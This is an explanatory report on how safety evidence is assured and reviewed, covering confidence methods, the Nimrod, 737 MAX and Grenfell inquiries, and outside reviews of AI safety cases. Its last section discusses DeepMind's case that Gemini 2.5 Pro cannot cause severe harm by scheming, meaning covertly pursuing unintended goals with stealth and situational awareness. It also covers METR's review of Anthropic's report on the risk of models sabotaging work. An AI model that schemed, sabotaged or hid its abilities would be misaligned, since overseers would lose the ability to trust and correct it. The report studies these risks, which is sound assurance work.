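Graydon and Holloway anticipated several objections. One is that a technique might work well in ordinary cases and fail only in extreme ones, but researchers would have to show this by testing how accurately typical analysts assess typical arguments. Another is that assessors need some method and have nothing better, but an untested number may be more dangerous than an untested opinion because it looks precise. Being systematic is also not enough, since a method that always answered "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

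They found one experiment that came close to a test. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of short arguments. Their technique's ratings typically differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a five-step scale, about as much as the students' own ratings differed when they judged the same argument twice. But Cyra and Górski had used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters, and agreement with students doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

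Later work has tried to repair the methods. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, trace one fault to the fact that Bayesian networks require the analyst to estimate how likely a conclusion is if one of its premises is false. These estimates are mostly guesswork, and they can keep belief in the conclusion high even when a crucial premise has failed. Their model leaves out the cases where a premise is false and calculates only a lower limit on belief in the conclusion. They report that it behaves as expected on the modified examples from the NASA study.

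Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, also say that their new method avoids the counterexamples. Their previous method multiplied the confidence in the smaller claims to get the confidence in a larger one. With 20 independent claims at 95 per cent each, this gives only 36 per cent. For claims that may not be independent, they had suggested adding up the doubts, which in this example gives zero confidence. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use. The new method takes account of why several smaller claims support a larger one, since two claims that support the same point in different ways should raise confidence. For an item of evidence, it multiplies how strongly the result supports the claim by the confidence that the necessary conditions hold, such as the clock working.

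A product of this kind can be lower than the figure from Bayes' rule because it leaves out the chance that the software complies although the process was unsound. In the alert example, the pass lowers the probability that the process was sound from 0.70 to 0.66, because unsound processes pass more often. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.97 gives 0.64, the probability that the process was sound and the software complies. A cautious regulator may want this figure, but anyone who reads it as the probability of compliance will think that the pass lowered that probability from the 0.80 the centre started with.

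Avoiding the known counterexamples removes a reason to distrust these methods, but it doesn't show that their results are accurate. Expressing confidence in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which decision makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

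### Recording doubts instead of averaging them

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter way of writing safety cases, and they use numbers to supplement the following assessment. The assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound and that every item of evidence is strong enough. She then reviews the recorded doubts and how the developer resolved them, and finally the doubts that remain. No credible doubt that could change the decision may remain.

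For the alert software, part of such a record might run like this:

- The report leaves out three slow runs. A network record shows a loose cable during all three. Resolved.
- The rig has one screen and the centre has fourteen. Engineers measured the extra delay at less than a tenth of a second. Resolved.
- The recorded traffic never contains two conflicts at once. Open until the team has run more tests.
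- A later change to the centre's network could slow the alerts. Nobody can rule this out. The centre accepts the risk and will measure the delay every month.

The last entry is a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge it by its likelihood and consequences, and they insist that accepting it be a conscious, recorded decision. The assessment ends with a "sentencing statement", in which the assessors explain how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether they would put the system into service.

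This deals with the problem of the incompetent engineers better than EviCA does. "The testers are incompetent" would stay on the list as an open doubt, no matter how many other entries the developer had resolved. The developer could also work out what to do next from that entry, but not from a score of 0.91.

As with any structured challenge, the people compiling the record can miss doubts and accept poor answers. Assessors also have to decide which doubts are credible, and they may disagree about that as much as they would about a number. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities mainly for less critical systems, where a developer may want to know how much confidence it would lose by doing less work.

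### One person behind many reports

A list of doubts, like a tree of claims, usually deals with one item of evidence at a time. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, 2025) became interested in this limitation after a real case. After a developer had issued its safety case, somebody discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. Every test that had used the equipment was in doubt, but the tree had no links between those tests.

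Hobbs and colleagues propose attaching a few facts to each item of evidence so that a program can search for suspicious patterns: who produced it, who approved it, the serial numbers of the equipment, the number of pages, and the times of submission and approval. In their extreme, imaginary example, Jill Brown writes ten verification reports and Bert Jones approves all of them between 16:50 and 17:00 on a Friday. Each report has a valid signature, so someone checking them one at a time could miss the pattern.

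They tried the program on a safety case they had written for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged a 29-page report that someone named Jane Green had approved less than three hours after it was submitted. It then found that she had approved almost all the verification reports. When it lowered the confidence in everything she had approved, the calculated confidence in the main claim fell by 67.68 per cent.

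Two decimal places are hard to justify here, especially as Hobbs and colleagues warn against spurious precision and treat the confidence levels as starting points. The warning about Green may also be a false alarm, because three hours is about six minutes a page. But it would be useful to know that almost everything depends on her, even without a percentage. The developer could check her competence or ask someone else to review a few of the reports.

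Sharing people and tools between reports can strengthen or weaken a case, depending on how the argument uses the reports. Suppose each of ten reports has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 35 per cent, and the chance that all ten are unsound is one in ten billion. If the only risk is a clock that all ten tests used, those chances are 90 per cent and 10 per cent. The shared clock therefore helps an argument that needs every report to be sound, but it greatly weakens one that relies on the reports to confirm one another, because ten reports then protect against a bad clock no better than one.

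Entering the facts by hand was tedious, though a developer's document system would normally hold most of them already. Knowing where to stop is harder. Hobbs and colleagues ask whether to include the equipment's suppliers, and then the suppliers of its parts.

### A second argument

For the most critical software, the CAA's SW01 rules deal with dependence by calling for a second, independent argument. The draft that Penny and colleagues describe grades the assurance a regulator needs from level 1 to level 5, mainly by how critical the function is. At the higher levels, the second argument needs its own direct evidence and backing.

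Penny and colleagues give two reasons for using more than one type of evidence. One type may not be enough to show that the target is met, as with testing when the target is a very low failure rate. Longer and more rigorous arguments also give the writer more opportunities to miss something, so evidence from another source is reassuring.

Researchers call this a two-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* connects it with the old idea that two heads are better than one. Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* compares the legs to separately written versions of a program and studies an idealised example with a Bayesian network. The comparison suggests that a second leg will add less confidence than it seems to if both legs can fail for the same reason.

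The alert example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the software passes two tests, each with the error rates given earlier.

| Evidence | Probability of compliance | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, process sound with probability 0.7 | 0.915 | 8.5% |
| Two passes on one rig, so that both processes are sound or both unsound | 0.929 | 7.1% |
| Two passes from unconnected processes, each sound with probability 0.7 | 0.966 | 3.4% |
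| Two passes, both processes certainly sound | 0.997 | 0.3% |

A second test on the same rig removes about a sixth of the doubt, while a second test from an unconnected process removes more than half. Good backing for both legs would remove much more doubt than either second test, as the last row shows. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if two sound tests miss bad software independently, and the joint-miss formula shows that both tend to miss the same hard cases.

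A second pass can reduce confidence. Suppose the second test is much harder but uses the same rig. If the rig is sound, compliant software passes only half the time and non-compliant software 5 per cent of the time. If the rig is faulty, all software still passes 95 per cent of the time. Taken alone, a pass on this test favours compliance. But after passes on both tests, the probability of compliance is 0.90, slightly lower than after the first. A faulty rig is much more likely than a sound one to pass software on such a hard test, so the chance that the rig is sound drops from 66 to 50 per cent, which makes the first pass weaker evidence of compliance.

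The second leg for the alert software should therefore avoid the test rig. It could be an analysis of the code's worst-case running time, done by people who took no part in the tests and had not seen the results. This analysis would not depend on the clock, the recorded traffic or the testers. Both legs would still rely on the same version-tracking system and the same definition of when an alert counts as displayed, and the writer would need separate backing for each of those.

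## Accidents after the evidence had been reviewed

In each of the three real cases below, people whose job was to check the safety evidence accepted it, and an accident followed. Official investigators later worked out what those people had read, what they had known and who had paid them.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. According to the UK government's official account, *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, fuel had probably overflowed from a tank, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into a bay containing a hot-air duct.

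According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the current guide for British military aircraft, it is at least as likely as not that no part malfunctioned. If so, the fuel valve and the duct both worked as designed, and routine maintenance would have found no fault. The danger was that the two were so close together, which could only be discovered by studying the design.

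The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to be that study. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified and assessed the hazards between 2001 and 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) then dealt with the hazards that remained and accepted the case, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000.

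The direct evidence was a set of reports on what could go wrong in each part of the aircraft and what would prevent or contain it. The Military Aviation Authority's manual goes through the errors that mattered most:

| Statement in the safety case | The real aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the bay would detect and put out a fire | The bay had no such equipment |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
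| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational Nimrods had about one leak a fortnight |

BAE cited in-service data for its view that leaks were improbable. But at one leak per million flying hours, 26 leaks a year would take 26 million hours, or nearly 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. The discrepancy is smaller if BAE meant the rate for each coupling, since an aircraft has many couplings, but according to the manual the estimate is still far too optimistic.

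Finding these errors did not require advanced analysis. An engineer at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could probably have corrected the first two from memory. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that none of the crews or engineers at Kinloss had helped to write the case, and very few even knew it existed. The people who wrote it may have known how to write a safety case, but they did not know how people flew and repaired the aircraft.

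BAE also left much of the work unfinished. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and 30 per cent were "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

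The reviewers could have discovered this by reading the reports. The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read BAE's work carefully. The team later classified H73 as tolerable when it dealt with the outstanding hazards. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

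QinetiQ would nevertheless have scored well for independence. It was a separate organisation, which is the highest grade in IEC 61508, and its customer was the MOD, not BAE. But its review was not thorough. A record like the timing specialist's would have shown that QinetiQ had read none of the documents in full. The Nimrod Review also found that QinetiQ never clarified its role and that the MOD never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, so each may have assumed that someone else was doing the checking.

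Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This argument from service experience would have failed EUROCONTROL's test of whether the product and its use had stayed the same. Engineers had added to the hot-air ducting in about 1979 and fitted permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. There had also been a recent warning when a duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

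Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Even allowing for hindsight, this claim has good support, because H73 was already on BAE's list and anyone who asked about the open hazards would have found it. It is less certain that the MOD would then have paid to modify an old aircraft it expected to retire.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. The MOD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave (2009) in *Nimrod Review*. The MOD also set up an independent regulator, now the Military Aviation Authority, and made named "duty holders" answerable for the risks of flying.

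Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be short, and he wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for crews and maintainers. In-house authors would know the aircraft better but be less independent of its operators, so the new regulator would have to provide the independence. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" because an author who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe tends to conclude that it is, but the name didn't catch on.

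The Military Aviation Authority admits in its manual that safety cases were still too often a store of evidence not linked to the overall argument. It commissioned research, which was reported in 2016, and rewrote its guidance. The current model has five parts, one of which is "confidence" in the safety case itself, so a military safety case now has a specific place for backing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

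Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights a function in the flight-control software, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act when the nose rose too far. It relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

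The direct evidence for MCAS was certification documents that Boeing had prepared, including analyses of how dangerous a malfunction would be. The danger depended heavily on how pilots responded. If they would quickly recognise and counteract a malfunction, it was tolerable, and one sensor might be enough. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Boeing had reason to doubt this assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and described the result as catastrophic. This was only one test, and the pilot might have done better on another day, but it was evidence against an important assumption. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about it, so the people assessing the system could not take it into account.

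During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to low speeds and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the horizontal tail each time it activated. Even a correct analysis of the earlier design could therefore be the wrong evidence for the aircraft that airlines bought, just as a report on version 4.1 of the alert software would be in a safety case for version 4.2.

#### Who checked the documents

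American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees worked in a unit under a scheme called organization designation authorization (ODA). They acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. The FAA chose which parts of the work to delegate.

After the second crash, the FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe and other places. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel reported weaknesses on both sides of the arrangement.

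The panel wrote of "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" with inadequate awareness of MCAS, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Boeing was partly to blame because it had not adequately briefed regulators on the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains that, as a result, the FAA could not properly have assessed the certification work that Boeing proposed to do on MCAS. A regulator needs to know how far a function can move the tail to judge whether the function is safe to delegate.

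Boeing's delegated employees knew the design much better than the FAA's engineers, who were independent enough to object but knew too little. However, the panel found signs that the Boeing employees faced "undue pressures", which left them less free to use what they knew. Combining such reviewers works only if the insiders tell the outsiders what matters, which did not happen reliably for MCAS.

The panel also complained that Boeing, in the documents it submitted to the FAA, had not evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", as Reuters quotes the report. A safety case would have the same flaw if it contained evidence for each of the smaller claims but nobody had checked whether together they establish the larger one. A specialist on sensors may accept that sensors sometimes fail, and a specialist on pilots may accept that crews can handle a nose-down command, without either of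 them considering a crew that faces repeated commands while the same faulty sensor sets off other warnings in the cockpit.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation, was harsher. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among its themes production pressures, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", the divided loyalty of delegated employees. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. The charge of concealment rests more on that report than on the panel's. The two largely agree on poor information, pressure on delegated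 staff and weak oversight, and the panel included people from the FAA, who had little to gain from reporting these problems.

#### The reforms

The aircraft itself needed a redesigned MCAS. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too far.

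Congress changed the certification system with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Several of its provisions match particular failures of backing:

- Manufacturers of airliners must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.
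- The FAA approves each employee whom an airliner manufacturer selects to act on its behalf, and gives them access to advisers on its own staff.
- Supervisors who interfere with these employees can face fines.

Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to Boeing employees. This is defensible, because the FAA would otherwise need to hire many engineers who know Boeing's designs as well as Boeing's own engineers do. But the employees who do this work still depend on the company. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly over pay and the order of layoffs.

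The FAA has also adjusted how much routine work it delegates. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that clear each new MAX for flight, and in September 2025 it began letting the company issue some of them again. That decision concerns how well the factory builds each aircraft and doesn't relax the rules on assessing a new design.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread to the outside of the building and climbed to the top, killing seventy-two people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a polyethylene core, with plastic foam insulation behind them. The building regulations required the walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* repeats the chairman's earlier conclusion that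 the walls did not.

A supplier could support a claim about such a wall with a large-scale fire test. Testers build a section of wall several metres high, with panels, insulation, fixings and barriers, then light a fierce fire at the bottom and measure how quickly the heat spreads upwards. A pass applies only to the complete system tested, because foam that survives behind a non-combustible panel may burn behind a combustible one.

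The inquiry examined three products in detail, and each manufacturer had misused its test evidence in a different way.

| Product | Fire test evidence | How the manufacturer used it | Who issued certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynobond 55 PE panels (Arconic) | "Very poor" results | Hid them from the public and from certification bodies | British Board of Agrément (BBA) |
| RS5000 insulation (Celotex) | A pass in 2014, with extra fire-resistant boards in the wall | Marketed the insulation for tall buildings on the strength of the pass | Local Authority Building Control (LABC) |
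| K15 insulation (Kingspan) | A pass in 2005, for one complete wall system | Marketed the insulation for high-rise buildings in all circumstances | BBA and LABC |

Arconic's case resembles the three slow runs that the alert team left out, except that the alert team may have believed its excuse. The panel became "extremely dangerous" when a fabricator folded its edges to make a "cassette" that hangs on rails, according to the inquiry, which Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released* quotes. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. Arconic denies wrongdoing and, according to The Independent, says that it did not conceal information from any certification body, customer or the public.

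Celotex used a more elaborate method in its 2014 test. The wall contained two sets of magnesium oxide boards, placed where they would help it pass, and the test report did not mention them. The report's description of the wall was therefore incomplete, even if all its temperatures were correct, and a designer who copied it would have built a wall that nobody had tested. Celotex was the main supplier of insulation for the tower. According to LBC, the company says it has since improved its process controls, quality management and marketing.

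Kingspan's 2005 test result is closer to the problem of appropriateness. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* explains that Kingspan knew the pass covered only the system on the rig, but used it for walls of every kind, even after changing the insulation itself. Kingspan's K15 made up only a small part of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, but the inquiry thought the company's conduct mattered more widely because it had created a market for combustible insulation on tall buildings, which Celotex then wanted to enter.

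#### The bodies that should have objected

A designer choosing cladding seldom saw the test reports and could reasonably assume that someone competent had. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that had become a private testing house, ran the Celotex test. The BBA and LABC issued certificates that architects and building inspectors relied on. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) monitored bodies of this kind. This long chain of evidence about evidence ended in a certificate from a recognised organisation, which a writer would normally feel entitled to accept without looking further.

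The inquiry found faults at every stage. It called BRE "complicit" in Celotex's strategy, in a passage that the NZ Herald quotes. It found that LABC had not taken basic steps to make its certificates accurate, that the BBA had been too willing to accommodate manufacturers, and that UKAS had been too ready to believe the bodies it monitored. The BBA's customers were the companies whose products it judged, and it needed to attract and keep them. The auditors in Gujarat had also depended for business on the factories they judged, but those factories mostly wanted reports to satisfy a regulator. Building suppliers could also use a certificate to sell more products, and the inquiry described the certificates as "a powerful marketing tool".

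Dishonesty by the manufacturers doesn't excuse the reviewers, because a review that works only when the producer is honest protects against very little. But it does affect the remedy. A moderately careful certifier would have noticed Arconic's poor results if they had been public, but could not have discovered a withheld test by reading the documents more carefully. The certifier would have had to ask for every test of the product, including failures, and have some way of finding out if the answer was incomplete.

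#### The reforms so far

In 2018, the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall, which removes the need to trust some of the test evidence. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator to oversee high-rise buildings. In January 2026, the regulator moved to a new public body under the housing ministry, according to the Fire Protection Association's *Government issues latest Grenfell Inquiry progress report* (2026).

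The inquiry's recommendations deal more directly with backing. It recommended that certificates include all the test results that support them, and that manufacturers give the regulator the full test history of each product. It also recommended a single construction regulator that would test and certify products itself. The government agreed to a single regulator but argued that letting it test and certify products would create a new conflict of interest. This objection has some force, because a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel might be slow to admit it. However, the regulator would not depend on manufacturers for contracts.

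The government accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations from this phase in full and nine in principle (Edwin Coe, *The Government's Annual Report 2026 on its response*, 2026). In its *Progress report September 2026* (2026), the UK government reported that it had completed 30 of 61 recommendations, which were these 58 and three left over from the inquiry's first phase. It had completed nine of the 28 on the construction industry, compared with 21 of the 33 on other subjects. Only one of the nine completed between May and September concerned construction. These counts give a new law and a minor change in guidance equal weight, but more than nine years after the fire, much of the work on testing, certifying and regulating buildings remains unfinished.

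### Comparing the failures

More independence would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. At Grenfell, the commercial relationship between manufacturers and certifiers was a central problem, and having someone else pay the certifiers might have helped a good deal. For the 737 MAX, more independence would have helped the delegated employees but not the FAA's engineers, who didn't work for Boeing and still knew too little. For the Nimrod, it would have made almost no difference, because QinetiQ was already free to ask about the open hazards.

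The reviewers all worked mainly from documents, and fairly cheap checks against something outside the documents could have exposed the errors. Somebody could have opened the Nimrod's bay and looked for the fire equipment. The FAA could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, triggered MCAS without warning and timed them. A certifier could have compared photographs of Celotex's wall under construction with the list of materials in the report. These checks would not have caught everything, and the right one is much easier to choose in hindsight. But a reviewer who makes several at random has some chance of finding a serious discrepancy. QinetiQ's sign-off had no chance of finding one, which makes it a clear example of probative blindness.

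The cases also differ in how far the producer can be blamed for deceiving the reviewer. At a meeting, BAE hid the number of hazards that were still open, but its reports showed them. Boeing and the cladding manufacturers held results that the reviewers never saw. A more thorough reading is the remedy when the developer has handed over the evidence, but when it might withhold some, the reviewer needs the right to inspect records and question staff, and the developer needs to face a penalty for withholding it.

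Accidents like these can show how a hazard gets past a review, but not how often weak backing leads to harm, because people know about these cases only through their outcomes. Suppose 1,000 systems had three accidents, all in systems with weak backing. Whether this is evidence that backing matters depends on how many of the 1,000 had weak backing, which might not be clear from the accident reports. If only 300 did, chance alone would put all three accidents in that group less than 3 per cent of the time, so the accidents would be strong evidence of a connection. If 950 did, chance would produce the same result about 86 per cent of the time, and the accidents would be hardly any evidence.

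Weak backing seems to be common. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including routine outsourcing, too little input from crews and audits that looked only at process. Most of the equipment those cases covered did not kill anyone. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about rail safety cases during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Many systems with poor safety cases are probably safe for other reasons, such as sound engineering, large margins or luck. Good reviews that prevented accidents are also not the subject of public inquiries.

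To learn how much backing matters, researchers would have to choose safety cases without knowing how the systems had performed, grade the backing for each case, and then compare the systems' accident records. Major accidents are so rare that researchers would probably have to count smaller failures instead, such as faults that the safety case had ruled out.

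## Outside review of AI developers' safety evidence

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, produce most of the safety evidence about their own models. They choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and decide what to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessors see only public information and public products, so they can seldom tell under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some companies show outsiders more, usually under private contracts, but can then strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

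The outside reviews published in 2025 and 2026 differ a good deal in what the reviewers could see. One team worked almost entirely from a published paper, while METR, the organisation that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, saw confidential material from several companies.

### A review from published documents

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. They used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

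Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review of this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

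The reviewers first studied safety-case methods. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together they examined its purpose, scope and logic, and worked out for themselves how a model used inside Google might cause severe harm. Finally, they weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

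The reviewers had trouble working out what the case was for. Google's published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but they could not tell whether it had informed the decision to deploy the model or was exploratory research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above a billion dollars, more than a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also had not specified whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory connected to it. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these details, a reviewer can't judge whether even accurate evidence is appropriate.

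The reviewers also challenged the argument's first step. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cited two accidents that caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

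CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Since both were accidents, DeepMind could restrict the premise to deliberate harm and keep much of its argument. It would then have to explain why a claim that the model can't cause severe harm doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

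DeepMind's tests gave less support than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They found that two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support and two were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Overall, they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly at what the tests measured, but weakly supported the claim DeepMind needed, that the model would lack these abilities in actual use.

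One of the counter-cases is in effect a request for a backing argument. DeepMind had tested the product but offered little evidence about the process behind the tests. The reviewers wanted independent checks of the test software, control over changes to the model, and evidence that the testers were competent. DeepMind's researchers had warned readers to take their human comparison figures "with a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". These admissions were honest, but the reviewers thought a process for assuring competence should have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

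#### How good was the review?

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they acknowledge that its purpose was unclear. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of their complaints are about things it was never meant to provide. They also praise DeepMind for making an unusually explicit argument and publishing its tests, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to one company.

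The reviewers credit their success to Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, but their account leaves this in doubt. Many of them, especially the most experienced, had already noticed many of the problems when they first read the case alone. They had studied the method shortly before, so it may have helped even then. But when they looked back at their first notes, they found several significant doubts that the structured work had never developed. One was whether DeepMind was arguing that the model was incapable of harm or that its overseers would stop it. Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence using probabilities. They found that the exercise helped them look at the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the results useful.

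The review is therefore good evidence that a small outside team can find important gaps in a published safety case. It can't show that using Assurance 2.0 reveals more gaps than careful reading by the same people would, since nobody tried both.

Several of the team's recommendations would make the next review quicker or harder to bias:

- Reviewers should assess the risks and pick out the weakest parts of the case before they read the developer's own assessment, and should do so individually before they discuss it.
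- The developer should name the decision the case supports, the exact system and setting, how long the case is valid and what would end its validity.
- It should explain how it chose its thresholds and human comparisons, and provide sample logs.
- If it has to withhold evidence, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.
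- The company should be the author, instead of named employees, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues or to receive criticism in public.

With closer contact, the team might have sent the case back as soon as it noticed the missing definitions. Instead, it spent much of its time writing descriptions of the system and its risks that DeepMind may already have had.

### Methods that few outsiders have checked

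DeepMind's case belongs to a young literature on how to argue that frontier AI is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine that literature in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They list 13 documents on what they call alignment safety cases, from AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and several research organisations. They report that none of the work they cite had been formally peer reviewed, and suggest that this is probably because the field moves so quickly.

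The list is illustrative, and two of its 13 documents are company safety policies, which journals don't normally review. Peer review is also a limited check, because referees seldom repeat an experiment or check the raw data. A paper on safety-case methods could pass peer review and still be little help in judging whether one company's test results are accurate. Barrett and colleagues published their review of DeepMind as a preprint too.

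But developers already rely on this literature. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies and refer to this literature, so a mistake in a method can spread to the evidence that several companies produce. Feakins and colleagues give examples that a referee from safety engineering might have caught. One template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument for why that evidence is enough. An influential paper recommends reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report repeated this advice. Haddon-Cave had proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and the British Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected the idea.

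Feakins and colleagues mainly object that this literature concentrates on the moment of deployment. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and argues that the model is therefore safe to release. An aircraft maker also runs tests, but it relies on decisions its engineers made throughout the design too. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to record similar decisions, such as which data to leave out of training. This would give reviewers more to check, although nobody yet knows how much a careful training process reduces the risk.

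### What METR could see inside Anthropic

METR's reviewers had much better access. Their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of Claude Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. From August 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

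METR also requested backing evidence by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR knew about every tool and setting needed to get the model's best performance. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also planned to interview employees who had not seen the answers and compare what they said with those answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistency.

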